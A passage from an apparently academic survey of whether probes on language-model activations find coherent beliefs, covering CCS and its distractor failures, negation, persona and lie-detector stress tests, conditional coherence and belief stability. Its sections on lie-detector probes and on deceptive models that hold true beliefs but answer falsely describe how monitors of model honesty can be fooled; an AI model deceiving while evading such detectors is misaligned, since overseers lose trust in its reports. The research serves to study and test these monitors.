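Polar Consistency roughly measures coherence, and the Contradiction Index roughly measures decisiveness. If all four outputs are 0.5, Polar Consistency is 0, its ideal value, so this measure alone can't detect a probe that has learned nothing. The Contradiction Index is then 0.5, where the ideal is 0. But it also penalises coherent uncertainty. For coherent outputs of q and 1 − q, it equals 2q(1 − q), twice the expected Brier penalty for a forecaster with credence q. Outputs of 0.7 and 0.3, for example, don't contradict each other but give an index of 0.42. Sadiekh and colleagues report a median of 0.41 for the larger models where the probe separated safe from harmful statements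 with at least 75% accuracy, a value that mild indecision alone could produce.

*Probing language models for coherent and decisive probabilistic beliefs* applied the measures to 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters. Probes reached 75% accuracy at 28% of the layers in the larger models and 1.6% in the smaller ones. Models trained to follow instructions had higher accuracy and lower contradiction scores than their base versions. The most informative test replaced the word "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this changed Polar Consistency by 0.27 on average and the Contradiction Index by 0.32, whereas switching between negated and reworded pairs changed them by only 0.03 and 0.07. The probes therefore responded to negation, not just to the presence of an extra token.

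It is less clear that the probes measured belief. Some of the pairs aren't negations of each other. For example, one pair consists of "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields", and a model could coherently give both a low credence. In all the pairs, the safe statement also differs from the harmful one in tone. A probe that had learned to detect hostile language could separate them without any information about which statements the model believes, much as the first direction on COPA tracked whether outcomes were pleasant or unpleasant.

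## Controlled experiments on whether such probes find the model's beliefs

Burns and colleagues based CCS on the idea that truth has consistency properties that few other features in a language model are likely to share. If many features share them, there is an identification problem, because the training objective doesn't determine which feature the probe tracks. Despite its low loss, a probe can then be coherent and decisive about something other than what the model believes. The sentiment direction that Schouten and Bloem found on COPA is a case that arose by accident. Other researchers have created such cases deliberately by adding a known feature to the texts and checking whether the probes follow it.

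### Any yes-or-no feature can reach zero loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that the CCS loss can't distinguish truth from any other yes-or-no feature of a question. Let h be any rule that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, for example 1 if the question has an even number of letters. Consider a probe that outputs q = h for the "Yes" text and q′ = 1 − h for the "No" text. The two terms of its loss are

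(h + (1 − h) − 1)² = 0 and min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

The second is zero because either h or 1 − h is 0. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss. Its final credence is h, so its answers depend only on the number of letters.

Their second theorem covers imperfect probes. For any probe and any list of yes-or-no answers, another probe gives exactly those answers and has the same loss. The new probe replaces both credences in a pair with one minus their value wherever the original answer differs from the desired one. For example, (0.9, 0.2), which means "yes", becomes (0.1, 0.8), which means "no". Both pairs have sums that differ from 1 by 0.1, and in both the most extreme credence is 0.1 away from certainty. The proof uses the symmetric indecisiveness term, which treats credences near 0 and near 1 alike. Under the original CCS loss, swapping the two credences gives the same result.

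The theorems show that such probes exist as mathematical functions. They don't show that a linear probe can compute them from a model's activations, or that training would find them. For example, a model may well have no direction that represents the number of letters in a question. The feature a probe learns depends on which features the activations contain and how prominent each one is, so only experiments can show which one it learns.

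### Appended words and opinions

Farquhar and colleagues tested CCS, the top principal component and k-means (a standard clustering method), with 50 random starts each. Their largest model was Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters. They also used T5-11B and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B trained to follow instructions.

The first experiment added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the film reviews and "Shed" to the rest. Both texts in a contrast pair got the same word. On Chinchilla, the label-free methods' accuracy at predicting sentiment fell to chance (50%). The top principal component and k-means separated the Banana reviews from the Shed reviews instead, and many of the CCS probes did so with 100% accuracy. T5-FLAN-XXL was less affected.

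A word shared by both texts can mislead a method that looks for differences between them. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, suggest this happens because models also represent combinations of features. For example, suppose that along some direction the "positive" text exceeds the "negative" text by 5 in every Banana pair and by 3 in every Shed pair. Subtracting the averages, as CCS does before training, removes the overall gap of 4 and leaves +1 for Banana and −1 for Shed. A probe along this direction then labels every Banana review positive and every Shed review negative.

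In the second, more realistic experiment, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and said, at random, that she thought the review was positive or negative. The label-free methods then mostly predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. One mention of her opinion was enough to cause this in Chinchilla and T5-11B, but it took several in T5-FLAN-XXL. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end of the text matched the one used earlier, rather than tracking an opinion.

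A third experiment avoided this ambiguity by leaving Alice's opinion unstated. In a few solved examples, Alice classified short texts by topic and gave wrong answers for those about companies because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave the answer Alice would have given, though these probes did well on other topics. The evidence is weaker here because the other label-free methods mostly gave the correct topic, T5-FLAN-XXL showed no such effect, and Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the result on three other models.

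Even ordinary changes in wording matter. Farquhar and colleagues used questions that invite common misconceptions, and added an instruction to interpret each question literally and avoid common myths. In another version, they attributed the answers to a Professor Smith who had received this instruction. Both additions improved the accuracy of the label-free methods on Chinchilla. Laurito and colleagues ran a similar test on Mistral-7B, with these accuracies in percent:

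| Method | Plain question | Literal instruction | Professor Smith |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 66 | 73 | 76 |
| Top principal component | 66 | 79 | 79 |
| Probe trained with labels | 81 | 81 | 81 |

The labelled probe did equally well in all three cases, which suggests that the instruction made the answer more prominent without adding information about it. A researcher without labels would have no principled way to choose among the wordings.

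### Negated sentences

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, changed the sentences instead of adding distractions. They first rebuilt Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell's labelled probe on LLaMA 30b. They trained it on simple statements about topics such as animals and cities, almost none of them negated, and then tested it on negations such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the range of accuracy over three late layers, in percent.

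| Test | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statements on a topic left out of training | 81–83 | 72–77 |
| Negations, after training on plain statements about other topics | 37–41 | 43–56 |
| Negations, after adding the topic's plain statements and negations from the other topic | 53–60 | 57–63 |

On scientific facts, the probes' accuracy dropped from above 80% to roughly 40% when the sentences were negated, and extra training raised it to 60% at best. A probe that ignored "not" and classified the rest of the sentence would get about 18% of the negated facts right, so these probes seem to have partly ignored the word. They had learned a feature that matched truth only in the kind of sentence they were trained on.

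To test CCS, Levinstein and Herrmann paired each statement with its negation. The probes reached very low losses, between 0.003 and 0.013, but their accuracy was only 50% to 57%. At two of the three layers, the average output was at least 0.97 for plain statements and below 0.04 for negated ones. These probes had learned to detect negation, which gives coherent and decisive outputs on every pair. At the third layer, the probe found some other feature unrelated to truth.

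Subtracting the averages prevents a linear probe from separating all the plain training statements from all the negated ones. But the published figures come from a small neural network, which can use differences that remain after the averages are equal. Levinstein and Herrmann tried other set-ups and got similar accuracy, so the probe's flexibility probably explains only part of the failure.

### Subtracting averages within clusters

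Laurito and colleagues propose cluster normalisation as a remedy. They average the two activation vectors of each contrast pair and cluster these averages. Within each cluster, they then subtract the mean "Yes" activation from the "Yes" activations and the mean "No" activation from the "No" activations. Averaging a pair keeps what its two texts share, such as the word "Banana", and should remove information about which text is true. In the numerical example, the Banana pairs form one cluster with a gap of 5, and the Shed pairs form another with a gap of 3. Subtracting each gap within its own cluster leaves nothing for a probe to learn about the word.

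The table gives their accuracy on film reviews with Mistral-7B, in percent.

| Method | Random words | Alice's stated opinion |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 53 | 56 |
| CCS with cluster normalisation | 77 | 77 |
| Top principal component | 51 | 68 |
| Top principal component with cluster normalisation | 81 | 69 |
| Probe trained with labels | 94 | 85 |

The remedy recovers much of the lost accuracy but barely changes the sensitivity to wording, where no distracting feature divides the texts into groups. Laurito and colleagues also say it doesn't separate a model's own knowledge from knowledge the model attributes to a character. It can't remove a feature that flips within a pair, such as sentiment on COPA, because averaging the pair cancels that feature along with truth.

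The size of the original problem is also uncertain. On Mistral-7B, only a few CCS probes followed Alice's opinion, even though average accuracy was close to chance. Probes on other models followed it more often, but still less often than Farquhar and colleagues had reported.

### Sensitivity to preceding context

Sentences before the claim can also be a distraction. *Truth-value judgment in language models* measured how a probe's credence in a hypothesis changes after a premise. For example, the premise that New York is in the northern hemisphere bears on which month has the shortest days there. On Llama-2-7B, one labelled probe gave hypotheses an average credence of 0.50 without a premise, 0.78 after a supporting premise and 0.24 after a contradicting one. These changes are in the right direction, although the probe's training examples contained no premises.

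The researchers then replaced the premise with an unrelated sentence or a string of random characters, and divided the resulting change in credence by the change the relevant premise caused. The ideal ratio is 0. For probes trained without premises, the average ratio was between 0.68 and 1.04 for random characters and between 0.79 and 1.22 for unrelated sentences. Training on examples with premises reduced these ranges to 0.43–0.57 and 0.56–0.67, respectively. The ratios can exaggerate the problem for probes that hardly respond to any premise. Still, irrelevant text often changed the credence about as much as relevant evidence did, in both labelled and label-free probes.

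The same study gives some evidence that the model uses the directions. When the researchers moved the activations of a premise towards "false" in several layers of Llama-2-13B, credences in hypotheses that followed from the premise fell by up to about ten percentage points, and credences in hypotheses that contradicted it rose. But the directions may reflect what the text asserts more than what the model would otherwise accept. In later layers, an instruction-tuned model was more likely than its base version to treat a stated premise as true even where this conflicted with its own evaluation.

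### Tests with more natural distractions

The experiments of 2023 and 2024 used older models and often artificial texts. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested CCS, principal components and several prompting methods on Llama 3.1 in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. Their results confirm the problem but show that its size depends on the distraction. In school mathematics problems, they marked one of two solutions at random by saying that a character agreed with it, by adding punctuation, or by changing its tense. The character's agreement lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. For most methods, punctuation lowered it by less than 5 points and tense by less than 2.

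A feature already in the data can be more harmful. Canavan and colleagues took political statements from a fact-checking website and asked whether they were factually correct. The answers from nearly every method matched the statements' political leaning better than their correctness. Only combinations of many principal components avoided this. Training on labelled number comparisons as well as the CCS loss helped in some tests, but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues tried cluster normalisation on some of their data, and it didn't change their conclusions.

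They also tested whether the methods give decisive scores only to questions that have an agreed answer. They mixed mathematics problems with liberal and conservative normative claims, which have no agreed answer. Good scores would be extreme for the mathematics and close to the middle for the politics, so the mathematics would account for nearly all of the variance in the scores. A share of about half would mean that the scores were similarly extreme on both. The mathematics accounted for less than 60% of the variance for every method that had no labels for the task, although some of these methods ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones more than 80% of the time. A decisive score was therefore little evidence that the question had an agreed answer.

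### Whether more claims would single out belief

Hess and Levine hope to narrow the search for beliefs by adding consistency checks based on the rules for "and" and "or". Canavan and colleagues do not test such checks, but the definitions already show which features the checks can exclude.

Coherence requirements do rule out a probe that tracks a randomly appended word. Suppose a separate coin toss decides whether "Banana" or "Shed" is appended to each of the claims A, B, and "A and B", and the probe accepts a claim if its word is "Banana". If the words are Banana, Banana and Shed, the probe accepts both A and B but rejects their conjunction, which is incoherent. Only four of the eight possible combinations are coherent, so the probe has an even chance of passing on one such trio and less than one chance in a million of passing on 20 independent trios.

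The richer rules also exclude a probe whose answers are all the opposite of the truth, because reversing every answer breaks the rule for "and" whenever one claim is true and the other false.

However, a logically consistent character's opinions satisfy every rule. If the character is certain about each claim, its opinions match a single world, so they stay coherent no matter how many claims are on the list. An uncertain but coherent character's opinions also pass, because coherence only requires the credences to come from some probability distribution, regardless of whose it is.

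Rewarding decisiveness makes this worse. If the model's own credence in a claim is a well-founded 0.7 and a dogmatic character is certain, the combined objective gives a better score to a probe that outputs the character's opinion than to one that outputs the model's credence.

Farquhar and colleagues predicted in 2023 that methods with additional consistency rules would avoid distractions like "Banana" but could still pick up the beliefs of simulated agents. They reasoned that a model of internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. They expect there to be too many such features to list and compare, though Collin Burns had suggested there would be few enough.

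Herrmann and Levinstein go further and expect many structures other than belief to be approximately coherent, even over a wider range of sentences. Their examples include being true at some particular possible world, being believed by most Westerners, and being true and easy to verify. Only the first, which is the case of the consistent character, passes an exact check in every case. If one of three people accepts only A, another only B, and the third both, then a majority accepts A and a majority accepts B, but a majority rejects "A and B". And if a truth is hard to verify, neither it nor its negation is both true and easy to verify, which breaks the rule for "not". A richer check would exclude more than their list suggests, but real probes are never exactly coherent, and on familiar facts these features nearly coincide with truth. Unlike majority belief, the share of people who believe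 a claim obeys every rule if each person's beliefs do, because it is an average of their opinions.

Including claims with known answers would rule out some characters, such as a flat-earther, but not a character who agrees with the model on all of those claims and differs only on the questions a researcher wants to ask.

### Characters' opinions in recent models

How much this matters in practice depends on how models represent the opinions of characters. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) trained a probe on ordinary statements labelled true or false, then had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical personas, such as Darwin. The model adopted the identity every time, but prompting changed its internal representation of truth very little. Still, for all 15 personas, the probe marked down false claims that the character would have believed, such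 as that light travels through an aether, less than similar claims that the character would have rejected. Even fine-tuning on in-character answers raised the probe's scores for the claims the character would have believed by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 is the average true one.

These results suggest that short role-play leaves the model's ordinary judgments readable. They don't show that a probe trained without labels would find those judgments, since Sturgeon and colleagues used labels to choose the direction. Such a probe could still pick a separate direction for the character's opinions. Longer interactions may also have stronger effects, as in the conversations in which Lampinen and colleagues saw a truth direction reverse.

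Training a probe on labelled data doesn't guarantee that it finds the model's beliefs either. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes trained this way on the same Llama model. In one test, the model played a persona who privately held a false belief, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, and who might or might not state it. Four probes almost always ranked true answers above false ones. Three did so only 62% to 75% of the time, and one always ranked the false answer higher.

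Another test presented both true and false answers as the replies of a persona, such as a conspiracy theorist. A probe that reads the model's response to "Did you lie?" ranked the true answer higher only 33% of the time, compared with 90% when the true answers came from the ordinary assistant. von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on simple facts, and included cases in which the instructions demanded a false answer, so that following instructions no longer coincided with truth. This probe ranked the true answer higher 98% of the time. The labels determined which of several coherent and decisive features the probe followed, which coherence and decisiveness alone can't do. But labels rule out only the alternatives that someone has thought to separate from truth. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all the tests for known confusions almost perfectly, yet ranked the persona's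 true answers higher only 17% of the time.

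## Experiments with probes trained on labels and then checked for coherence

Training a probe on statements labelled true or false never compares the probe's credences in different claims, so researchers can check the trained probe for coherence and treat the result as evidence about the model. The strength of that evidence depends partly on the labels, because correct answers are coherent and a probe that reproduces them will be coherent too, whatever the model believes.

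### Four requirements for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements for belief in a language model are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree, and the better it meets all four, the more useful it is to call it a belief.

Accuracy means that the credences are mostly right on questions whose answers one would expect the model to know. Beliefs are supposed to help explain why language models perform so well, and mostly false beliefs wouldn't. Herrmann and Levinstein consider asking only for reasonable beliefs, because a model trained on misleading text could be reasonable and still wrong, but reasonableness is much harder to test. They compare the researcher to someone interpreting an unknown language, who starts with obvious matters such as whether it is raining. Starting this way limits the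 test to settled facts, where truth nearly coincides with other properties, such as acceptance by scientists. High accuracy therefore can't show that a probe has found belief rather than one of these properties.

Coherence covers logical combinations of claims as well as different wordings of the same claim. Standard theories of rational belief require it, and so does sound measurement, because a method should give the same result for "Paris is in France and Proust was French" when the two halves are swapped. Without some coherence, it would also be unclear what to attribute to the model. If it had a high credence in "seven is larger than two" and a low one in "two is smaller than seven", we could not use either credence to determine which number the model believes is larger.

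Uniformity means that one way of reading credences works across subjects. It matters in practice because labels exist only for some topics, and a probe is most useful on the others. A model might instead represent truth along a different direction for each topic. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that it would then have beliefs in some sense, but researchers would not know where to look for them. They mention weak evidence of such variation from Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found that the direction for plain statements about cities differed from the one for negated statements.

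Use means that the model relies on the representation to produce its output, as people act on their beliefs. Researchers can test this by changing the model's activations. For example, if a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain, but recommends a newspaper after researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", that is evidence of use. A general test is harder to design because the effect of a belief depends on the model's goal. True beliefs help both an honest model and a deceptive one, but lead them to give opposite answers.

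Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether credences must also stay stable as a conversation brings in new information.

### A third answer besides true and false

A probe with two classes must place every statement somewhere between true and false, even a statement about a city the model has never encountered. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that this makes an output of 0.5 ambiguous. The model may be uncertain, or the probe may simply be unable to separate the cases. They distinguish three states according to how strongly the model's internal knowledge supports a statement and its negation:

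- true, if the support for the statement reaches a threshold
- false, if the support for its negation reaches a threshold
- neither, if both fall short

The third class separates two kinds of indecision. Suppose a three-way probe gives one statement probabilities of 0.48 for true, 0.48 for false and 0.04 for neither, and gives another 0.02, 0.03 and 0.95. The probe is split evenly between true and false on the first statement, but confidently classifies the second as one on which the model has no view. A measure based on entropy would now penalise only the even split, because entropy is high for the first statement and low for the second.

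The third class also changes what counts as incoherent. If negation swaps "true" and "false" and leaves "neither" unchanged, the negation of the second statement has a 0.03 probability of being true, and the two probabilities of "true" sum to 0.05. This pair is coherent under the three-way scheme, but the first CCS term would give it a penalty of 0.90 out of a possible 1.

To train such a probe, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad needed statements about which a model could have no belief. They generated names that don't exist and combined them, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Their three datasets cover the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words, and each includes negated statements. The probe, called sAwMIL, consists of three linear classifiers, each separating one class from the other two, and a final step that turns their scores into three probabilities.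 The probe uses every token instead of only the last, because "The city of Riga is in" has no truth value until the next word, and nobody knows in advance which token's representation will encode it.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. Several two-way probes that could abstain still often classified the invented statements as true or false with high confidence. The three-way probe was more accurate and transferred better between datasets. To test whether the models use the direction this probe labels "true", the researchers shifted activations along it. This affected correct sentence completions differently from random completions, with a standardised effect of 0.44, compared with 0.16 for a simple two-way probe.

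They also conclude that models don't encode truth and falsehood as opposites, because the "true" and "false" directions did not point exactly away from each other. The training alone could produce this result. The "true" classifier has to separate true statements from invented ones as well as from false ones, which tilts its direction away from the invented statements. The "false" classifier's direction tilts away from them too. If the three classes lay at the corners of an equilateral triangle, the two directions would have a cosine similarity of −0.5 instead of −1. The finding still suggests that "neither" isn't just the midpoint between true and false.

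It is less certain that the "neither" class represents the absence of a view. A classifier could detect invented names by their unusual spelling, without any information about what the model knows. The class also leaves out familiar questions that nobody can answer yet, such as how a coin will land tomorrow.

### Testing statements of the form "Given x, P"

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) built on this method in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, the most extensive coherence test of probes trained on labels. They applied it to the same three subjects in 12 models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. For each model and subject, they trained one three-way probe on single statements and another on sentences of the form "Given x, P", where x and P are both statements from the dataset.

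A truth table supplied the labels for the second probe. If x is true or neither, "Given x, P" has the same status as P. If x is false, it is neither. Write T, F and N for the probabilities of true, false and neither. Three readings, for P, for x and for "Given x, P", are coherent if one distribution over the nine combinations of x and P could produce them all. Dies and colleagues prove that this is the case exactly when

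- T(P given x) ≤ T(P)
- F(P given x) ≤ F(P)
- F(x) ≤ N(P given x)
- N(P given x) ≤ N(P) + F(x)

Each line follows from the truth table. "Given x, P" can be true only if P is true, and false only if P is false. It is neither true nor false whenever x is false. If x is not false, it is neither only when P is neither.

The first inequality holds even though clouds make rain more likely. Suppose clouds and rain each have probability 0.5 and always occur together. "Given clouds, rain" is then true with probability 0.5 and neither true nor false with probability 0.5, while the ordinary conditional probability of rain is 1. The ordinary value is the probability that the sentence is true divided by the probability that it is either true or false. Dies and colleagues leave out this division in their main analysis, so a shift from "true" to "neither" counts as a loss of support for P.

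They measure incoherence by projection. The distance is the square root of the average squared change that the nine probabilities need to become coherent. Here is an invented example, with probabilities in the order true, false, neither:

| Statement | Reading | Nearest coherent values |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90, 0.06, 0.04 | 0.877, 0.070, 0.053 |
| x | 0.92, 0.03, 0.05 | 0.908, 0.054, 0.038 |
| Given x, P | 0.80, 0.08, 0.12 | 0.823, 0.070, 0.107 |

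The readings violate the second inequality by 0.02 and the fourth by 0.05, and the distance is 0.017.

Dies and colleagues computed this distance for nearly 30 million pairs of statements. In each pair, P was a statement that the first probe classified as true, and x was any other statement that the probe did not classify as false. For the median model, the median distance was 0.015 for cities, 0.052 for medicines and 0.062 for word meanings. No model was exactly coherent on more than 0.21% of pairs in any subject. Dies and colleagues describe the probabilities as approximately coherent.

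If x is certainly not false, F(x) is 0, and the inequalities hold only if the readings for "Given x, P" and P are identical. Two separately trained probes will almost never agree exactly, which explains why exact coherence is so rare. Since the probe had not classified x as false, F(x) was often small, so the test mostly measures whether the reading for P stays the same when another statement precedes it.

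The reading usually changed in one direction. Depending on the model and subject, "Given x, P" had too high a probability of being neither true nor false in 68% to 97% of pairs, and too high a probability of being false in 45% to 94%. Its probability of being true was too high in at most 13%. Averaging over nine numbers can also make a large change look small. If the last reading in the example were 0.61, 0.13 and 0.26, the distance would be 0.062, the same as the median for word meanings, even though mentioning x would have cut the probability that P is true from 0.90 to 0.61.

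The test also checks only one pair at a time, and credences that pass every pairwise check can still conflict in larger groups, as the weather credences did.

In a second version of the experiment, Dies and colleagues trained one probe on "x and P" to estimate all nine combinations, and another on "P and x". The estimates depended on the order of x and P, by an amount that varied considerably between models and subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein's example about Paris and Proust describes the same kind of failure.

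### Equally strong beliefs that differ in stability

Dies and colleagues wanted the conditional readings for another purpose. A model may give similar credences to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but if it also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, its belief about Oslo is more fragile. The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb holds that a belief should stay probable given anything the believer does not reject. Dies and colleagues turn this into a score, which they call graded belief stability:

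stability of P = the share of statements x for which T(P given x) > t

The threshold t is the lowest probability of "true" among the statements that the probe classifies as true. It ranged from 0.36 to 0.56. Average stability for the median model was 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for word meanings. Stability didn't consistently increase with model size.

The strength of a belief explained between 39% and 47% of the variation in stability for the median model, depending on the subject. Some of the remaining variation was shared across models. Dies and colleagues adjusted for strength and compared the models in pairs. In 99% of pairs, beliefs that were unusually stable or fragile in one model tended to be so in the other. The correlations were modest, with medians between 0.23 and 0.31. Features of the statements themselves, such as awkward wording, could produce them.

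To test whether stability predicts behaviour, Dies and colleagues paired beliefs of nearly equal strength but different stability. They asked the model whether each statement was true or false, then challenged the answer three times with remarks such as "I'm not convinced." After each challenge they recorded the probability of the model's original answer. The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject.

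This supports the idea that two beliefs of equal strength can differ in how well they withstand a challenge, but the effect was small and uncertain. The median difference in movement was between 0.01 and 0.03 per challenge. The 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero in 11 combinations, entirely below it in one, and included zero in the other 24. Movement also includes increases in confidence, so it doesn't measure only giving in. The effect was weaker in base models, though these are not trained to hold conversations.

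A low stability score may also reflect incoherence, a simpler explanation than the Oslo example suggests. Almost all the statements paired with a claim about Oslo concern other cities and should not affect the probe's credence in it. Coherence limits how much any statement x can lower a credence, since T(P given x) can't be lower than T(P) − F(x). With a threshold of 0.5, a belief at 0.95 can coherently fall below the threshold only if x is more than 45% likely to be false. Instability in strong beliefs is therefore usually a form of incoherence. This resembles the earlier finding from *Truth-value judgment in language models* that irrelevant sentences shift a probe's credences about as much as relevant evidence does.

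### How much of the coherence comes from the probe

Dies and colleagues say that their probabilities are estimates based on the model's representations, not direct observations of its credences. This caution is justified because the truth table that defines coherence also supplied the training labels for "Given x, P". A probe that predicted every label with certainty would have a distance of 0, even if the model had no coherent beliefs and the probe had only computed the answer from information about x and P.

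Calibration also encourages coherence. Dies and colleagues fit a further model that converts the classifiers' raw scores into probabilities by minimising a logarithmic score against the labels. The logarithmic score is proper, so, like the Brier score, it rewards coherence even without a separate coherence term. This may help explain why cities, the subject with the most clear-cut facts, had the smallest distances.

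On the same models, a support vector machine, another linear classifier, gave distances similar to those of the main probe. A simpler probe based on class averages gave larger distances, particularly for cities and word meanings. At least part of the measured incoherence therefore comes from the probe, and the same may be true of the measured coherence.

However, the probes could not simply have memorised their labels, because the test statements concerned cities, medicines and words that were absent from training. The information about truth must come from the model. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of probe on Llama-3.1-8B after replacing its weights with random numbers. These probes could barely tell true statements about animals from false ones, whereas probes trained with the real weights separated them perfectly. A more revealing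 coherence test would use only statements that the probe gets wrong. If the probe gives a false claim a high probability of being true, and its readings for related claims fit that mistake, the coherence can't come from copying the labels.

### Probes tested on logical forms they were not trained on

Another way to reduce the influence of the labels is to withhold some logical forms from training. Bao and colleagues trained probes only on plain statements about six topics, such as animals, cities and inventors, and tested them on their negations. Levinstein and Herrmann had earlier found that labelled probes generalised poorly to negated sentences. Bao and colleagues suspected that the models caused this poor generalisation.

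Each probe's score was how often it ranked a random true statement above a random false one. Random guessing would score 50%, and any higher score counted as success.

| Model | Topics on which the probes generalised to negations |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

In the stronger models, the type of probe made little difference. This supports the view that more capable models represent truth more consistently across negation, and that a simple probe is enough to find this representation. On Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on single statements also beat chance on statements joined by "and" or "or". They did better on "and" than on "or" for three topics.

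A good ranking does not imply coherent credences. Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to true plain statements, 0.6 to false ones, 0.8 to true negations and 0.5 to false negations. It ranks every true statement above every false one, both among plain statements and among negations. But a true claim and its negation get 0.9 and 0.5, a false claim and its negation get 0.6 and 0.8, and both pairs sum to 1.4 instead of 1. The threshold for success was also low, since a probe that ranks 51% of pairs correctly passes. These results show that one direction carries information about truth across logical forms, which is necessary for coherence but far from sufficient.

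The evidence for uniformity is stronger. Probes trained on simple facts also worked on exam questions and trivia, and they generally ranked answers to the exam questions better than probes trained on those questions did. Bao and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each trivia question, and 55% of the answers were correct. One of the probes accepted 80% of the answers, and 64% of those were correct. The researchers add that such probes probably track the overlap between truth and what people widely believe, because the model learned from human text.

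Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, by contrast, conclude that common probes do not find a reliable direction that transfers between subjects. Both studies included Llama-3.1-8B, so the choice of model doesn't fully explain the disagreement. Bao and colleagues tested only whether true answers rank above false ones. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also required the probe to recognise statements about invented things, which is harder, so a direction that passes the first test can fail theirs.

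In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements. They trained linear probes on the activations passed between layers and on the outputs of single attention heads, which move information between tokens. Large models did well on accuracy and on use, as shifting activations along a probe's direction reliably changed the model's behaviour. Training on varied data produced directions that were consistent across subjects. Calibrated probes and tests across datasets showed only moderate coherence. The results were especially encouraging for single heads, and Mendozza and Søgaard argue that the findings support attributing beliefs to language models under some standard philosophical theories.

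This combination lends some support to the worry that a method such as CCS, which looks for the most coherent signal, could miss the signal that guides the model's behavior.

### Forecasts and actions

Most of these experiments use settled facts, but probes can also help with forecasts. In 2026 researchers trained probes on the activations of Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model fine-tuned to predict events, whose stated forecasts could be accurate but poorly calibrated. The probes were substantially better calibrated than the stated forecasts, both for this model and for two larger ones. Removing an influential source from the prompt often changed the forecast without changing the model's written reasoning. The probes tracked such changes much better than the reasoning did, and predicted their direction in 84% of cases.

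Calibrated forecasts can still be incoherent with each other. Suppose it rains on half of all days. For one wording of the question, a probe always outputs 0.5. For another, it outputs 0.9 on half of the days, when rain is 90% likely, and 0.1 on the other half, when rain is 10% likely. The probe is perfectly calibrated for each wording, but it gives the same claim two different credences every day. Tests of coherence on forecasts have mostly used the probabilities that models state rather than probe outputs.

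Probes can also show whether a model's actions fit its beliefs, which is relevant to the requirement of use. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b move through a small maze, where it had to fetch a key and open a door to reach a goal. At each step the model saw a text map, reasoned, and chose one of four directions. The researchers used probes to estimate its credences about its position, the key and the door, and inferred from its choices how much it valued each situation.

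The belief-action gap is the expected value of the best action minus the expected value of the action the model took, both calculated from the decoded credences. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.8 that it is in room A and 0.2 that it is in room B. Going left is worth 1 in room A and 0 in room B, and going right is worth 0 in room A and 1 in room B. Going left then has an expected value of 0.8 and going right has an expected value of 0.2, so a model that goes right has a gap of 0.6.

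Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when Okcu and colleagues forced an answer before any reasoning, and 0.268 after reasoning. The actions therefore fitted the decoded credences better after reasoning, even though the credences had become less decisive, with entropy rising from 1.49 to 2.09. The credences also became less accurate. The probe's top guess for the position was right 35% of the time before reasoning and 13% afterwards.

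The size of the improvement is uncertain because it depends on the inferred values. These predicted only 29% of new actions before reasoning and 45% after it, while random guessing among the four directions would get 25%. If a value model predicts actions badly, sensible choices can look inconsistent. Okcu and colleagues also fitted separate values before and after reasoning, so the two gaps may be on slightly different scales.

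Still, the results show that a model can act decisively without having decisive credences about the situation. The average probability of the action the model eventually took rose from 0.35 early in the reasoning to 0.92 near the end, and the preferred action typically stopped changing about halfway through. In three illustrative failures, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and then chose that direction anyway. Okcu and colleagues also edited activations from which probes could easily read the relevant information, but this gave them only limited control over the action. Replacing the text of the reasoning, by contrast, often changed the action.

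## Tests of the probabilities that models state

Researchers can test a model's stated probabilities for coherence without seeing its activations or knowing the correct answers. They ask about several related events, treat the answers as prices, and work out how much a bettor could be sure of winning at those prices. The method therefore suits commercial models whose activations are not public, and forecasts of events years away. It provides weaker evidence about the model's inner credences, because a model could have coherent credences and distort them when stating them.

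### Coherent credences behind incoherent statements

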